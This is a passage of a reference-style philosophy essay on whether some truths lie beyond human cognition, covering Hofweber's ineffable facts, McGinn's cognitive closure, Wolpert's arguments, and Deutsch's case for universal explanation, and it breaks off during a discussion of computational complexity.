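# Limits of human understanding and the possibility of perspectives beyond human cognition

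## What it means for something to lie beyond human understanding

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether humans could understand everything, given enough time and effort. Some hold that parts of reality are closed to us because the human mind is a biological organ that does certain jobs and not others. Others hold that human language, mathematics and machines have no such limit. Philosophers also disagree about whether a mind much more capable than ours could see human life from a standpoint we cannot reach, and whether we would have any reason to accept its conclusions.

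In a 2022 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, illustrates the problem with his dog. The dog can sit on command and fetch a ball, but Wolpert suspects it cannot imagine that the metal can holding its food was made from processed rock, or that the white lines lengthening across the sky come from machines of similar origin, which look small only because they fly so high. He then wonders whether the dog can know that such ideas exist. Presumably it cannot, and does not feel that anything is missing. A person unable to conceive of some other set of ideas might not notice anything missing either.

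Levine's *thinking both sides of the limits of human cognition* describes a dog called Luca who has questions about his owner, such as when he will come home, and sometimes gets answers. Luca is also allowed to run off the leash in a park in Cambridge, Massachusetts, because the city has licensed him as a resident pet, and he wears a tag that shows this. He is aware of the tag, at least when somebody first puts it on him, but he has no question about the licence, so he is not waiting for an answer about it.

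John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), thought there might be spirits with faculties far above ours. He held that our ignorance does not limit their knowledge, just as a mole's blindness is no argument against an eagle's eyesight. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), contrasted the human intellect, which depends on the senses for its objects, with one that would grasp its objects directly by thinking. He believed that we can form a bare notion of such an intellect but have no idea how it could be possible.

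### Facts, theories and judgements

People tend to confuse two questions about the limits of human understanding. The first is whether there are facts that humans cannot even state or think, just as a dog, on Wolpert's guess, cannot think about where its tin came from. The second is whether humans might state a theory correctly and use it every day without understanding it. The comparison with dogs doesn't help answer the second question, because dogs do not write theories down.

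A separate question is whether a superhuman mind could judge human affairs better than humans can. (A superhuman mind is any mind, real or imagined, whose cognitive capacities greatly exceed those of humans, whether alien, divine, enhanced or artificial.) The existence of facts that humans cannot represent would not settle this. If all such facts concerned the deep structure of space, a mind that knew them might have nothing to add about whether a certain marriage was a mistake. And even if humans could represent every fact, a mind that could remember ten thousand marriages in detail and compare them might still judge this one better than the couple or their friends, without using any idea that they lack.

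The questions sometimes overlap. Luca cannot represent the fact that he has a licence, and that fact determines where he may run. But the clerk who issued the licence has never smelled the park as Luca does, and someone can know many facts about a creature and still be a poor judge of what matters to it.

### Unknown, unknowable, ineffable

Most of what people do not know is unknown only because nobody has looked or worked it out yet. Some things, however, are unknowable. The philosopher Thomas Hofweber, in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, gives the example of whether the number of grains of sand on Earth on 18 February 1923 was odd or even. Nobody counted them, and presumably no surviving evidence could reveal the number. Yet anyone can easily understand both possibilities, one of which is true.

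An ineffable fact is one that humans could not represent in thought or language even with unlimited time and memory. Knowing a fact requires representing it, so every ineffable fact is also unknowable. But an unknowable fact need not be ineffable, as the sand example shows. Hofweber also distinguishes the ineffable from the incomprehensible. For example, we can easily say that something exists, even though we may be unable to comprehend why anything does.

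His definition also leaves out much that people ordinarily call beyond words:

- A woman who says that words cannot express how glad she is can describe her gladness accurately enough, as very great. Her words fail only to make the listener feel it.
- A mystic who has an insight and cannot put it into language has still thought it, so the insight is not ineffable in this sense.
- The thought "I am hungry now" might, on a very fine way of individuating thoughts, be available to one person at one moment. That would make ineffable truths plentiful and uninteresting, and Hofweber therefore counts contents more coarsely.
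- A photograph of some ineffable event would represent it in a way, but what is at issue is whether anyone has concepts that fit it.

A related term, cognitive closure, comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn. A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to a grasp of it. McGinn thinks human minds are closed in this way to the link between brain and consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, derive three conditions from this definition. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind. Our inability to observe anything past the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because an extraterrestrial in our position would share it, whatever its faculties. Likewise, if some natural processes are truly random, even a godlike mind could not predict them with certainty. Second,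 the obstacle must hold in principle, rather than result from a lack of time, interest or money. Third, it must be complete, so that a true theory of the thing is impossible to reach, rather than just difficult.

### Limits in practice and in principle

Hofweber again uses sand to illustrate a limit in practice. His example is the exact distance between every pair of sand grains on Earth. He puts the number of grains at roughly 10²⁴, which makes about 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs. Reading out one distance per second would take around 10³⁰ times the present age of the universe, so no one will ever think the whole fact. But it consists only of plain statements about two grains each, joined by "and". Hofweber calls it "de facto ineffable" and sets it aside, because our concepts are good enough for it and only our lifespan is too short, whereas a limit in principle would remain whatever our resources.

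Hofweber accepts that how much to grant people in this thought experiment is partly a matter of choice. He grants them unlimited time and memory but keeps the basic cognitive setup of a human being fixed. It is not obvious that one can do both. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, mentions that human working memory holds no more than about seven items at once. Someone who could hold a billion would be a rather different creature from us, and might have different kinds of thoughts, not only longer ones. This hardly matters for the sand, since one can consider two grains at a time, but it matters more for a proof or a plan whose parts make sense only together.

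### Ineffable facts and the incommunicability test

Claiming that ineffable facts exist can seem self-defeating, since whoever makes the claim is already talking about them. Hofweber answers that stating a fact differs from saying something about it. Stating a fact requires uttering a sentence with that content, but one can say true things about a fact without stating it, for instance that one cannot state it. The paradox does arise for an ineffable object, meaning one about which nobody can say anything true. If such an object existed, one could truly say of it that nobody can say anything true about it, which is a contradiction.

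Nobody can give an example of a fact that is ineffable for humans, because stating the fact would express it. Anyone who believes in such facts has to argue for them in general terms, and seeming examples tend to fail. Suppose nobody ever thinks or speaks of a certain object. Anyone who thought or stated this fact about the object would make it false, but its content is still thinkable.

Hofweber proposes the incommunicability test to identify truths that are beyond us in the strong sense. The test involves a hypothetical being that grasps some truth and has also mastered our language. The truth is beyond us in principle if the being could not convey it to us, whatever help it gave, and only out of reach if it could.

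We can quickly rule out some candidates for things beyond human understanding. If thinking about a particular object requires some causal connection with it, then we cannot think about individual things so distant that no signal from them could have reached us. But an alien without this limitation could tell us its name for such a thing, and we could then use that name, much as people today refer to Socrates without having met him.

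Properties may work the same way. The alien might lend us one of its predicates, such as Hofweber's invented "is wallereanesfsa", and we could then say truly of something that it is wallereanesfsa without understanding what we had said. But this seems too easy, since the alien could just as well give us a name for an entire truth, such as "Bob", and we could say that Bob is true. Hofweber concedes that this would achieve little. He therefore allows us names for objects but not for facts or propositions, and leaves open whether to exclude names for properties too.

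The remaining candidate is structure, which is where Hofweber thinks we should look for facts that are ineffable in the sense that matters. Our simplest sentences attach a property to an object, but some truths need more than that. "The bridge fell because the bolts rusted" joins two whole sentences with "because", and there is no obvious way to reduce it to a subject and a predicate. We happen to have "because", but there may be other structures for which human thought has no equivalent, and borrowing a name would not give us one.

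Nobody can run the test, because no such being is available. Even if one were, its failure to explain something so far would be weak evidence that it could never succeed, since there might be a better way to teach it that the people being taught would be poorly placed to recognize. The test cannot be applied to a dog at all, because a dog has no language like ours for its owner to master. The dog's difficulty with the tin may therefore be different in kind from any difficulty of ours.

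### Having a theory and grasping it

People can describe something accurately without being able to picture it. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) call the ability to produce an accurate theory or description of some part of the world "representational access". They call an intuitive grasp of that theory or description "imaginative understanding".

They illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Dragging a square, which has 4 corners, into a third dimension produces a cube, which has 8. Dragging the cube into a fourth dimension doubles the corners again, to 16. The tesseract has 32 edges: 12 from the cube's starting position, 12 from its final position, and 8 traced by its moving corners. A schoolchild can follow this, and mathematicians can go much further, studying the figure's symmetries and its projections into three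 dimensions. But it is doubtful that any of them can visualize a tesseract the way people visualize a cube. The curvature of space-time is similar. GPS depends on an accurate theory of it, but no physicist imagines it as easily as an apple falling from a tree.

Vlerick and Boudry point out that we can have either access or grasp without the other. An astronomer in 1400 could fully grasp Ptolemy's Earth-centred system and still be wrong about the heavens. Quantum mechanics may be the opposite case. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, yet Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel prize for work in the field, remarked that nobody understands it. We can also have both, as with a true theory that we grasp, or neither, as with a true theory that we could never find and could not understand even if somebody showed it to us.

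Imaginative understanding is the vaguer of the two notions. Boudry and colleagues decline to say exactly what lacking it means, and it comes in degrees. A student of quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, while an expert often senses that a conclusion is wrong before being able to say why. Some of what people report as an inability to understand may be only unfamiliarity. The fact that a theory would bewilder us does not prove that we could never arrive at it.

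### One brain or many, wall or swamp

A limit on a single unaided brain need not be a limit on people with scaffolding, which is the writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and other people that extend what one brain can do. Human eyes cannot see X-rays, but X-ray film converts them into a visible image. No scientist could model the Earth's climate in her head, but climatologists routinely do it with computers. People disagree about whether scaffolding could eventually remove every limit.

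Boudry and colleagues count other minds among the scaffolds. They write that probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but that the scientific community does so collectively. "Understands" may not mean the same thing when applied to a community. Someone who wanted to follow a superhuman mind's reasoning about her own life would not be satisfied to learn that several thousand people could each follow one page of it.

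Boudry and colleagues suggest that inquiry is more likely to meet a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last but none becomes impossible, than a wall that stops it completely. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who thought that each advance in science makes the task harder and increases the need for division of labour. Over one career, or even a century, it could be hard to tell whether a field had reached a wall or a swamp. A problem that has resisted everyone for two hundred years might be closed to us, or it might need an instrument that nobody has built. A swamp would still be a limit in practice if the next step required more resources than any society could provide.

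## The case that some truths are closed to human minds

In 1991 the philosopher Owen Flanagan gave the name "new mysterians" to thinkers who suspected that nobody would ever completely explain consciousness. He borrowed it from the rock group Question Mark and the Mysterians. The name now covers anyone who holds that some questions are permanently beyond the human mind. Boudry (2017), in *Are there "mysteries" that will forever baffle us?*, lists the linguist Noam Chomsky, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Steven Pinker among them. In his summary, they argue that a dog will never understand prime numbers or polyphonic music, so there must also be things that humans will never understand, and that it would be arrogant to think otherwise.

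### Problems, mysteries and unthinkable thoughts

Chomsky distinguishes problems, which are unsolved questions that minds like ours could solve, from mysteries, which such minds could never solve. Another species might find some of our mysteries trivial. Chomsky thinks our abilities and limits have the same origin. Children learn a language quickly from fairly little speech because they are born ready for languages of a certain kind, and this readiness would make other kinds very hard for them to learn. He supposes that people are likewise born ready to find certain kinds of scientific theory and not others.

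In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that if a mind's built-in structure limits which concepts it can have, there are thoughts it cannot think. He called this condition "epistemic boundedness". It would apply to any finite mind, human or superhuman.

A limit on basic concepts isn't enough to establish Fodor's conclusion, however. Just 26 letters are enough to write every English word, and perhaps a limited stock of basic concepts, with good enough rules for combining them, could likewise express every truth. Fodor also needs the claim that some truths require concepts nobody could build out of our basic ones.

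### McGinn on consciousness

McGinn names a particular truth that he thinks is closed to us, which is how the brain produces consciousness. Kuhn, in *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, quotes him calling it "a mystery that human intelligence will never unravel". In "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989), McGinn starts from the differences between animals. What is closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and what is closed to a monkey may be open to us. Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu (2020), in *McGinn’in Bilişsel Kapalılık Tezinin Bir Değerlendirmesi*, sets out the argument he then gives, which runs roughly as follows:

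1. Some natural property of the brain explains why brains produce consciousness.
2. We could form a concept of this property only through introspection, meaning attention to our own experience, or through perception of the brain.
3. Introspection presents our experiences to us, but does not present them as depending on a brain.
4. Perception presents only spatial features of the brain, such as its shape and texture, and any spatial feature would leave us asking how *that* could produce an experience.
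5. So we can never form a concept of the property.

McGinn also argues that we could not understand a theory of how the brains of creatures such as bats produce their experiences. The theory would have to use concepts of those experiences, and we cannot have such concepts. David de Léon illustrates the point with a blind man who cannot fully grasp the concept of a visual experience.

McGinn calls his position "transcendental naturalism". He thinks that consciousness is natural and that the missing property may be quite simple. He suggests that there could be creatures who easily see how brains produce minds but cannot work out how the planets move.

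The second step of McGinn's argument is the most doubtful. Nobody has perceived the charge of an electron. Physicists formed the concept by building theories to explain things they could perceive. The argument therefore depends on the claim that no future theory of the brain could introduce anything but more spatial properties.

McGinn also conjectures that humans understand a thing by identifying its basic parts and the laws by which they combine. He calls this "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings", or CALM. It works for a molecule, since atoms and their bonds account for what the molecule does. But McGinn holds that we cannot understand in this way how conscious states result from parts of the brain. Adding neurons gives a larger network, but it is hard to see how that produces pain. He thinks that the self, free will, meaning and knowledge resist the method too, which would explain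 why philosophers have argued about them for so long.

CALM is a claim about human psychology, so it would need evidence about how people actually understand things. It also has to fit the physics people have already produced. The state of an entangled pair of particles is not fixed by the states of the two particles taken separately, yet physicists have an accurate theory of such pairs. McGinn could answer that this theory still uses parts and laws, but then CALM is broad enough that a theory of consciousness might fit it too.

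### Bewilderment as evidence

Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn sets out to show that humans lack representational access to the truth about consciousness, but offers evidence only that they lack imaginative understanding of it. McGinn writes that it is "numbingly difficult" to make sense of consciousness emerging from matter, and that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". He is describing how it feels to think about the problem. People once found it just as absurd that the Earth moves, that organisms too small to see can kill a person, and that solid objects are mostly empty space, yet scientists established all three.

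Vlerick and Boudry also complain that McGinn hardly mentions neurons or synapses, although he believes the answer consists of scientific propositions. And they suspect the question itself may be a bad one. Someone who asks how an immortal soul enters and leaves the body, for example, will never get a natural explanation, because nothing in the world corresponds to the question.

According to McGinn, philosophers usually respond to the problem of consciousness by reducing consciousness to something familiar, declaring it irreducible, treating it as magic, or denying that it exists. He thinks people who feel they have solved the problem in one of these ways are deluded. Vlerick and Boudry think he overlooks the reverse case, in which scientists have a true theory of consciousness that never feels satisfying.

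Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu defends McGinn by arguing that cognitive access to a theory requires grasping it from the inside as well as representing it accurately. She thinks the mind-body problem persists partly because nobody can make intuitive sense of the answers, so a correct theory that left everyone as puzzled as before would not solve it. McGinn's wording gives her some support, since he defines closure as the inability to reach "a grasp" of a property or "an understanding" of a theory.

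But Vlerick and Boudry note that McGinn readily allows us access to modern physics, which is extremely counterintuitive. If physicists can have access to quantum mechanics without grasping it intuitively, he cannot demand an intuitive grasp only for the brain. His defenders could say that we are closed to quantum mechanics too, but then closure would be much milder than it sounded, because people closed to a theory could still discover it, test it and use it to build lasers.

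The objection does not answer all of McGinn's case. His argument about introspection and perception does not rest on bewilderment, and Vlerick and Boudry mention CALM only in a footnote. They also say they have not shown that the human mind can understand everything. McGinn has given reasons why consciousness is hard to explain, but not a convincing reason why nobody could ever explain it.

### Minds that evolved for local problems

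Other arguments for closure do not depend on any one example. Hofweber gives four, and the most familiar is about evolution. Any thought we have must fit the way our minds work, and our minds developed among medium-sized, fairly stable objects, some of which our ancestors had to eat or avoid. Much of reality, such as the very small, is not like this. So we should expect our minds to be good at representing the surroundings they evolved in, but not good enough to represent everything.

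McGinn reasons the same way. The blog post *Colin McGinn* (Man Without Qualities, 2012) quotes him describing human intelligence as "a local, contingent, temporal, practical and expendable feature of life on earth".

Wolpert adds that high abstract intelligence is very rare among animals, while eyes, immune systems and the ability to pick one voice out of a noisy crowd are common, even though they all require complicated machinery. He thinks the simplest explanation is that such intelligence usually does an animal more harm than good. Gram for gram, brains use more energy than any organs except the heart and liver. He writes that in evolutionary terms "it is stupid to be smart". If a complete science required a mental ability that neither helped our ancestors survive nor was a side effect of one that did, natural selection would have removed that ability or never produced it, and we would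 not have a complete science.

However, we don't know whether any such ability exists. Nobody on the savanna needed to do particle physics either, yet people can do it, presumably as a side effect of abilities that were useful. Hofweber's example has the same difficulty. We know that the very small is unlike the world of medium-sized objects because physicists managed to represent it. Vlerick (2014) stresses that the mysterians are claiming a limit in principle. The fact that our brains were shaped for local problems makes limits in practice very likely, but it is much weaker evidence for a limit in principle.

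In reply, Wolpert accepts that the gap between what our ancestors needed and what Einstein could do is puzzling, and he explains it by scaffolding. Writing and technology extended human thought, which produced better technology, which extended thought further. But he suspects that this process has only enlarged the abilities we started with and added no new kinds. The gap between us and our ancestors might then be, in his word, a "divot" compared with everything we will never reach. This is possible, but Wolpert offers no way to tell a new kind of ability from a very large extension of an old one. Algebra, for example, lets people do things that nobody could do by counting on fingers, but it is not clear whether it is a new kind of ability or an extension of counting.

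### From the bee to something above us

A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not the fact that Greece is having an economic crisis. *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (Hofweber, 2016) gives the example of a squirrel, which cannot represent the fact that social media are central to marketing. Squirrels can probably represent more than simpler animals can, and humans more than squirrels. We can then imagine aliens or gods who stand to us as we stand to the squirrel, and who could list facts that we cannot represent. Hofweber adds that the argument doesn't require these beings to exist, because any facts they could list would be there anyway. Thomas Nagel uses a similar comparison, with people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine, to argue against Donald Davidson's doubts about thoughts that we could not translate.

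The evidence that some truths are closed to us is that every other animal we know of misses a great deal. Imagining aliens who understand more than we do makes it easy to believe that we are somewhere in the middle of a scale of understanding, but it isn't evidence that the scale continues above us. If we say the aliens could list facts we cannot represent, we have already assumed that such facts exist, which is what the argument was meant to show.

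How far that pattern extends to us depends on what the lower animals lack. If a bee has fewer concepts than we do, then we may have fewer than someone else. But Hofweber admits that a bee may have no concepts at all and may only carry information, as tree rings carry information about age. In that case, humans differ from bees in having language-like thought at all, and there may be no further step of that kind. He answers that the aliens might still have conceptual thoughts that we cannot have, as well as higher forms of representation. That is possible, but if bees have no concepts, comparing ourselves with them gives us little reason to expect it.

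### More facts than sentences

Hofweber's counting argument uses only mathematics. A human language has finitely many basic words and finitely many ways of combining them, and every sentence is finite. We can therefore list all possible sentences, starting with the shortest and putting those of equal length in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call a collection countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

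The real numbers, which include every infinite decimal, are not countable. Given any list of them, one can construct a decimal that differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. This decimal is not on the list. For every real number *r*, there is a different fact, that *r* is a real number. So there are more facts than sentences, and most of the facts have no sentence of their own.

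The same sentence can state different facts on different occasions, as "I'll have another one of those" does, but Hofweber doubts that this answers the argument, because nobody can point at a real number. A person with infinite time could recite all its digits, but then Hofweber could choose a larger collection. However many facts we can state, some set *S* has more members, and for each member *a* there is the fact that *a* belongs to *S*.

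The argument is valid, but its result is less interesting than it looks because the facts it identifies are trivial. We already know the general truth that covers them, that every real number is a real number. We only lack a name for each number, and Hofweber's own notion of the ineffable allows us names for objects. He thinks his four arguments still work if we have such names, but the version about real numbers doesn't seem to, since "*r* is a real number" is an ordinary sentence once we have a name for *r*.

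The argument also applies to any other mind that uses finite sentences. An alien with a million times our vocabulary, or even a countably infinite one, would still have only countably many sentences, so it too would miss uncountably many facts. Only a mind whose individual thoughts could be infinitely long would avoid this limit, and such a mind would differ from any finite superhuman mind as much as it would from us.

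### Why should our minds match reality?

Hofweber's remaining argument is that if humans could represent every fact, the exact match between the world and what we can represent would need an explanation, because it would be odd for the two to match by accident. The world has shaped our minds, which may explain why our thoughts are often accurate, but not why we could represent everything. The match would make sense if our minds had shaped the world instead, but electrons existed before people did. Without some explanation, we should expect that there are facts we cannot represent.

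This is the best of the four arguments, because it puts the burden of proof on those who claim a perfect fit. It needs only a single ineffable fact to succeed, so it doesn't establish how many there are or what they concern. It would fail if there were some reason why any mind that can represent a certain amount can represent everything. An odometer can show every whole number up to 999,999, and this is no coincidence, because it has six wheels with ten digits on each. The two sides disagree mainly about whether human language has a comparable property.

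### Counting species

Wolpert also gives a statistical argument. We can be sure that every other species that has ever lived on Earth is unable to fully understand physical reality, because its members could not follow parts of our science. Only our own case is undecided. Wolpert suggests treating the other species as data and applying an argument like Laplace's rule of succession, which he admits is crude.

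The rule estimates how likely a run of identical results is to continue. It treats every possible rate *p* of the trait, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. At a given rate, the chance that all *n* cases have the trait is *p*ⁿ, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all the rates. The chance that *n* + 1 cases all have it averages 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next case has the trait too, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 11/12 after ten cases. Wolpert mentions billions of species but gives no calculation. If *n* is one billion, the chance that humans are *not* deficient comes to about one in a billion.

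Before humans existed, none of Earth's billion species had done any science. Under the rule, the next species would have had about a one in a billion chance of doing any, and it would have been 99.9 percent likely that none of the next million species would. Anyone who relied on the rule then would have concluded that Earth would not produce a scientific species in the foreseeable future.

This shows that Laplace's rule is unsuitable here, though it does not refute the rule, since unlikely events sometimes happen. The rule applies when we have no reason to think the next case differs from the earlier ones, as with draws from a well-mixed urn. But we singled out humans, and we judged the other species deficient because they cannot follow human science. We already know that we differ from them in that respect. The other species may still be evidence that brains have limits, but counting them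 adds very little.

Wolpert's second statistical argument is that because the range of mental abilities across all species has grown over evolutionary time, future organisms will probably have kinds of ability that no living species has. This is more plausible than his first argument, but it does not show that those organisms will know truths closed to us. For example, although we do not navigate by echo as bats do, we can use instruments to describe what they detect.

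### Mathematics in the form of language

Wolpert's most original argument is about the form of human mathematics. Every human proof is a finite series of statements, and each statement, such as "1 + 1 = 2", is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human language has the same form. Wolpert compares writers who think it fortunate that our language is so well suited to logic, and hence to the laws of physics, to an ant that can describe the universe only in terms of scent trails and congratulates itself on having just the right ability. He suspects that our mathematics has this form because we developed language for talking to one another around a fire, and that our mathematics captures only a small part of reality.

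Wolpert sees another sign of this in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes almost all the others in terms of objects and the arrows between them. Many mathematicians find this unity beautiful and think it shows something about mathematical reality. Wolpert thinks it may instead show how simple the minds that made the mathematics were.

Either reading is possible, so category theory is weak evidence for both. Mathematics also looks like language because mathematicians have to write it down and check one another's work. Finite strings can describe things that are not finite strings. Wolpert mentions logics with infinitely long sentences and machines more powerful than any ordinary computer, both of which people study in ordinary papers. He replies that these papers only refer to such structures, and that we cannot hold the structures themselves in our minds. But that sounds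 like a lack of imaginative understanding, since mathematicians know a great deal about π even though nobody can hold all its digits in mind.

He treats some better-known limits in a similar way. No computer program can correctly say, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. An imaginary machine with an "oracle" could answer this for ordinary programs but not for all machines of its own kind, and the same limit applies to each more powerful kind of machine. However much we improved our minds, there could be more powerful ones. Wolpert then sets these results aside because we can state them. We understand the sentence "This program never stops" even if we cannot find out whether it is true.

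A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can follow chemicals in water, but it cannot understand our questions, their answers, or even what a question is. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality requires something as basic as questions and answers that we could never conceive of, and so could not even ask about.

His example helps show what a deep limit would be like. We would not feel puzzled by it, since puzzlement requires a question. But the example has the same weakness as the honeybee. A paramecium presumably has no concepts at all, so it isn't a simpler thinker that lacks one idea. Wolpert admits that our present reasoning cannot settle the matter. He suggests that we might one day ask extraterrestrials, or more capable descendants, whether biological or artificial. They might know the answer, though it is less clear that we could understand it.

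### Integers that never meet a fraction

If there are ineffable facts, it is strange that we never run into them. Hofweber points out that nobody opens a door, looks inside and finds something that no human concept fits. Scientists do not regularly report that the next step in their research is unthinkable. A creature that could think only of things whose English names begin with *b* would keep noticing things that it had no concept for. Our own limits, if we have them, must be much harder to notice.

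Hofweber explains this with the whole numbers, or integers. In *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he asks us to imagine that the integers can think. They have names for one another and can add, subtract and multiply. Mathematicians say that the integers are *closed* under these operations, which means that the answer is always another integer, as with 7 minus 4 or 8 times 3. It would seem obvious to the integers that there is nothing else, since they never get any other kind of answer.

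Between any two integers there are infinitely many fractions. Someone who knew only the integers could never reach these by adding, subtracting or multiplying. Given just one fraction, ½, they could reach many more, such as 1½ and ¼, but never ⅓. With the concept of division, they could reach every fraction. Mathematicians call the integers a sub-algebra of the fractions because they form a closed system inside a larger one.

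The sub-algebra hypothesis is that the facts we can represent form a closed system of this kind within all the facts there are. Hofweber replaces addition and multiplication with relations such as causing and explaining. Whenever we can represent an event, we can also represent its cause, and whenever we can represent a fact, we can also represent its explanation. So ordinary inquiry never leads us to facts we can't represent. There would be a few exceptions, such as the question "What are all the ineffable truths?", which we can ask but could not answer.

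Hofweber concludes that we should be humble about some questions and not others. The answers to why a car won't start or what killed the dinosaurs lie within our system, and ineffable facts give us no reason to doubt them. But when we ask whether everything is material, or whether everything is in space and time, we may be in the position integers would be in if they could ask whether everything is an integer. We could state the right answer, since it is just yes or no, but the wrong one would seem obvious. Hofweber still thinks metaphysicians should pursue such questions, but should trust their conclusions less than other people can trust theirs.

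This bears on what a superhuman mind might tell us about ourselves. Whether a certain marriage was a mistake looks like a local question. If Hofweber is right, we could at least state the reasons for the answer, so it would be surprising if a superhuman mind claimed to have reasons that no human could state. Such a claim would be less surprising about the place of human life in reality as a whole, because he expects us to go wrong on questions of that kind.

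The hypothesis also fits badly with McGinn's position. We can represent the fact that brains produce consciousness. If our system is closed under explanation, we can also represent the explanation of that fact, so McGinn's favourite example is not an ineffable fact. Hofweber notes that it is unclear whether McGinn means a limit on what we can represent or on what we can understand. The hypothesis could be reconciled with McGinn's position if he means a limit on understanding, but then he is claiming much less than his talk of missing concepts suggests.

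One difficulty with the analogy is that Hofweber gives the integers a very poor language, which a footnote describes as having no variables and no words like "some" or "every". If the integers had these, they could ask whether there is a number that makes 1 when added to itself. They would probably say no, but one of them might wonder what such a number would be like, and give it a name. Mathematicians have extended their numbers in much this way, for example when they introduced a square root of −1. Our language does have these words, so our system may be easier to escape than the integers' system.

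Hofweber says that the hypothesis, unlike the idle worry that there might be invisible people in the room, is supported by positive reasons. These are his four arguments and the fact that we never seem to encounter ineffable facts. But we would also never encounter them if there were none, so the case for the hypothesis can be no stronger than the four arguments. All four treat the facts as a collection that exists independently of our language, so that we can compare its size and contents with what we can say. Hofweber has argued elsewhere that this picture is mistaken, and that without it there would be no ineffable facts.

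## The case that no truth is closed to human minds

Some thinkers believe that humans could understand anything that any mind could. One of the boldest is David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing. A *Physics Today* review of his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* gives the book's theme as the "universality and unlimited problem-solving ability" of human reason. The philosopher Donald Davidson reached a related conclusion by thinking about translation, and Hofweber by thinking about what the word "everything" does in a sentence. Boudry and colleagues more cautiously claim only that nobody has shown any truth to be closed to us.

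### Universal computers and universal explainers

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time. It follows a table of simple rules, such as "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". One such machine might add numbers and another might sort names. Turing showed that a single machine, called a universal machine, could do the work of all of them by reading a description of another machine from its tape and carrying out that machine's steps. Apart from its limited memory, a phone is universal, so it can be a calculator, a map or a chess opponent without being rebuilt.

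Anyone who can follow written rules and has enough paper and time can do by hand whatever a universal machine does. Deutsch adds a claim about physics, that a universal computer could imitate any physical object, including a brain, as accurately as we like. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a forum discussion, quotes him as saying that he proved this in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. If he is right, a universal computer could do anything that a superhuman mind made of ordinary matter could do.

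Deutsch uses this against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In the passage reproduced in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that we lack something no machine could supply, Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch considers no better than appealing to the supernatural.

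He also argues that we cannot draw a boundary around the part of the world we can explain. If inexplicable things outside the boundary affected things inside it, we could not really explain the things inside either. Hofweber's thinking integers suggest a reply. Fractions do not affect the integers' arithmetic, and facts we cannot state might likewise not affect our ordinary explanations.

### Running a program and understanding it

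In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rule book for answering questions in Chinese. The man matches the symbols on each question to the rules and hands back good answers, but he doesn't understand them. Someone who worked through a superhuman mind's program with a pencil would likewise produce its answers without understanding them.

On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* make this objection. One says that any understanding would belong to the person and the pencil together. Einstein said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was, but this was because he could read his notes and think further with them. The commenter also imagines trying to explain semiconductor physics to his kindergarten self. The boy could have learned each logical operation in the calculation without knowing why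 he was doing it, and if he forgot the result, he could not have worked it out again.

The LessWrong user alanf defends Deutsch by pointing out that he distinguishes universal computation from universal explanation, so he does not have to say that running a program is the same as understanding it. On Deutsch's view, people come to understand things by guessing at explanations and criticizing them. A good explanation can be far shorter than the calculation it replaces. For example, a person can understand why a kettle boils without following every molecule. alanf asks where a limit on our understanding could come from, if not from speed or memory.

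The way a mind gets new ideas may limit what it can understand. We can infer little about which ideas a mind can reach from what its brain's parts could compute. Even simple systems can be universal, meaning they can carry out any computation. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules, is universal, but nobody thinks it produces explanations. A dog's neurons could presumably form the circuits for any computation if someone could rewire them, but no amount of training will get a dog to do algebra.

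Unlike dogs, humans can learn a new method from a written description, which supports Deutsch's view. But his argument also requires that human guesses can eventually reach any explanation, and that doesn't follow from universal computation. If a future surgeon rewired a woman's brain until she understood whatever the superhuman mind does, it isn't clear that she would still have a human mind.

### Possible and feasible

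Suppose a couple have 100 possible wedding guests and a long list of conditions, such as "if Ann comes, Ben must not". Each guest is a yes-or-no variable, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible guest lists, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion lists a second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years to check them all, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A million computers, each a million times faster, would finish in about 40 years. But adding 40 more possible guests would bring the time back up to about 4 × 10¹³ years.

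The program for this search is short, and any universal machine could run it. So just because a universal machine could do something does not mean that anyone ever will. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to this. Complexity theory studies how the work grows as a problem gets bigger. If a method takes *n*² steps for *n* guests, going from 100 guests to 200 multiplies the number of steps by four. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same change multiplies the number by 2¹⁰⁰.

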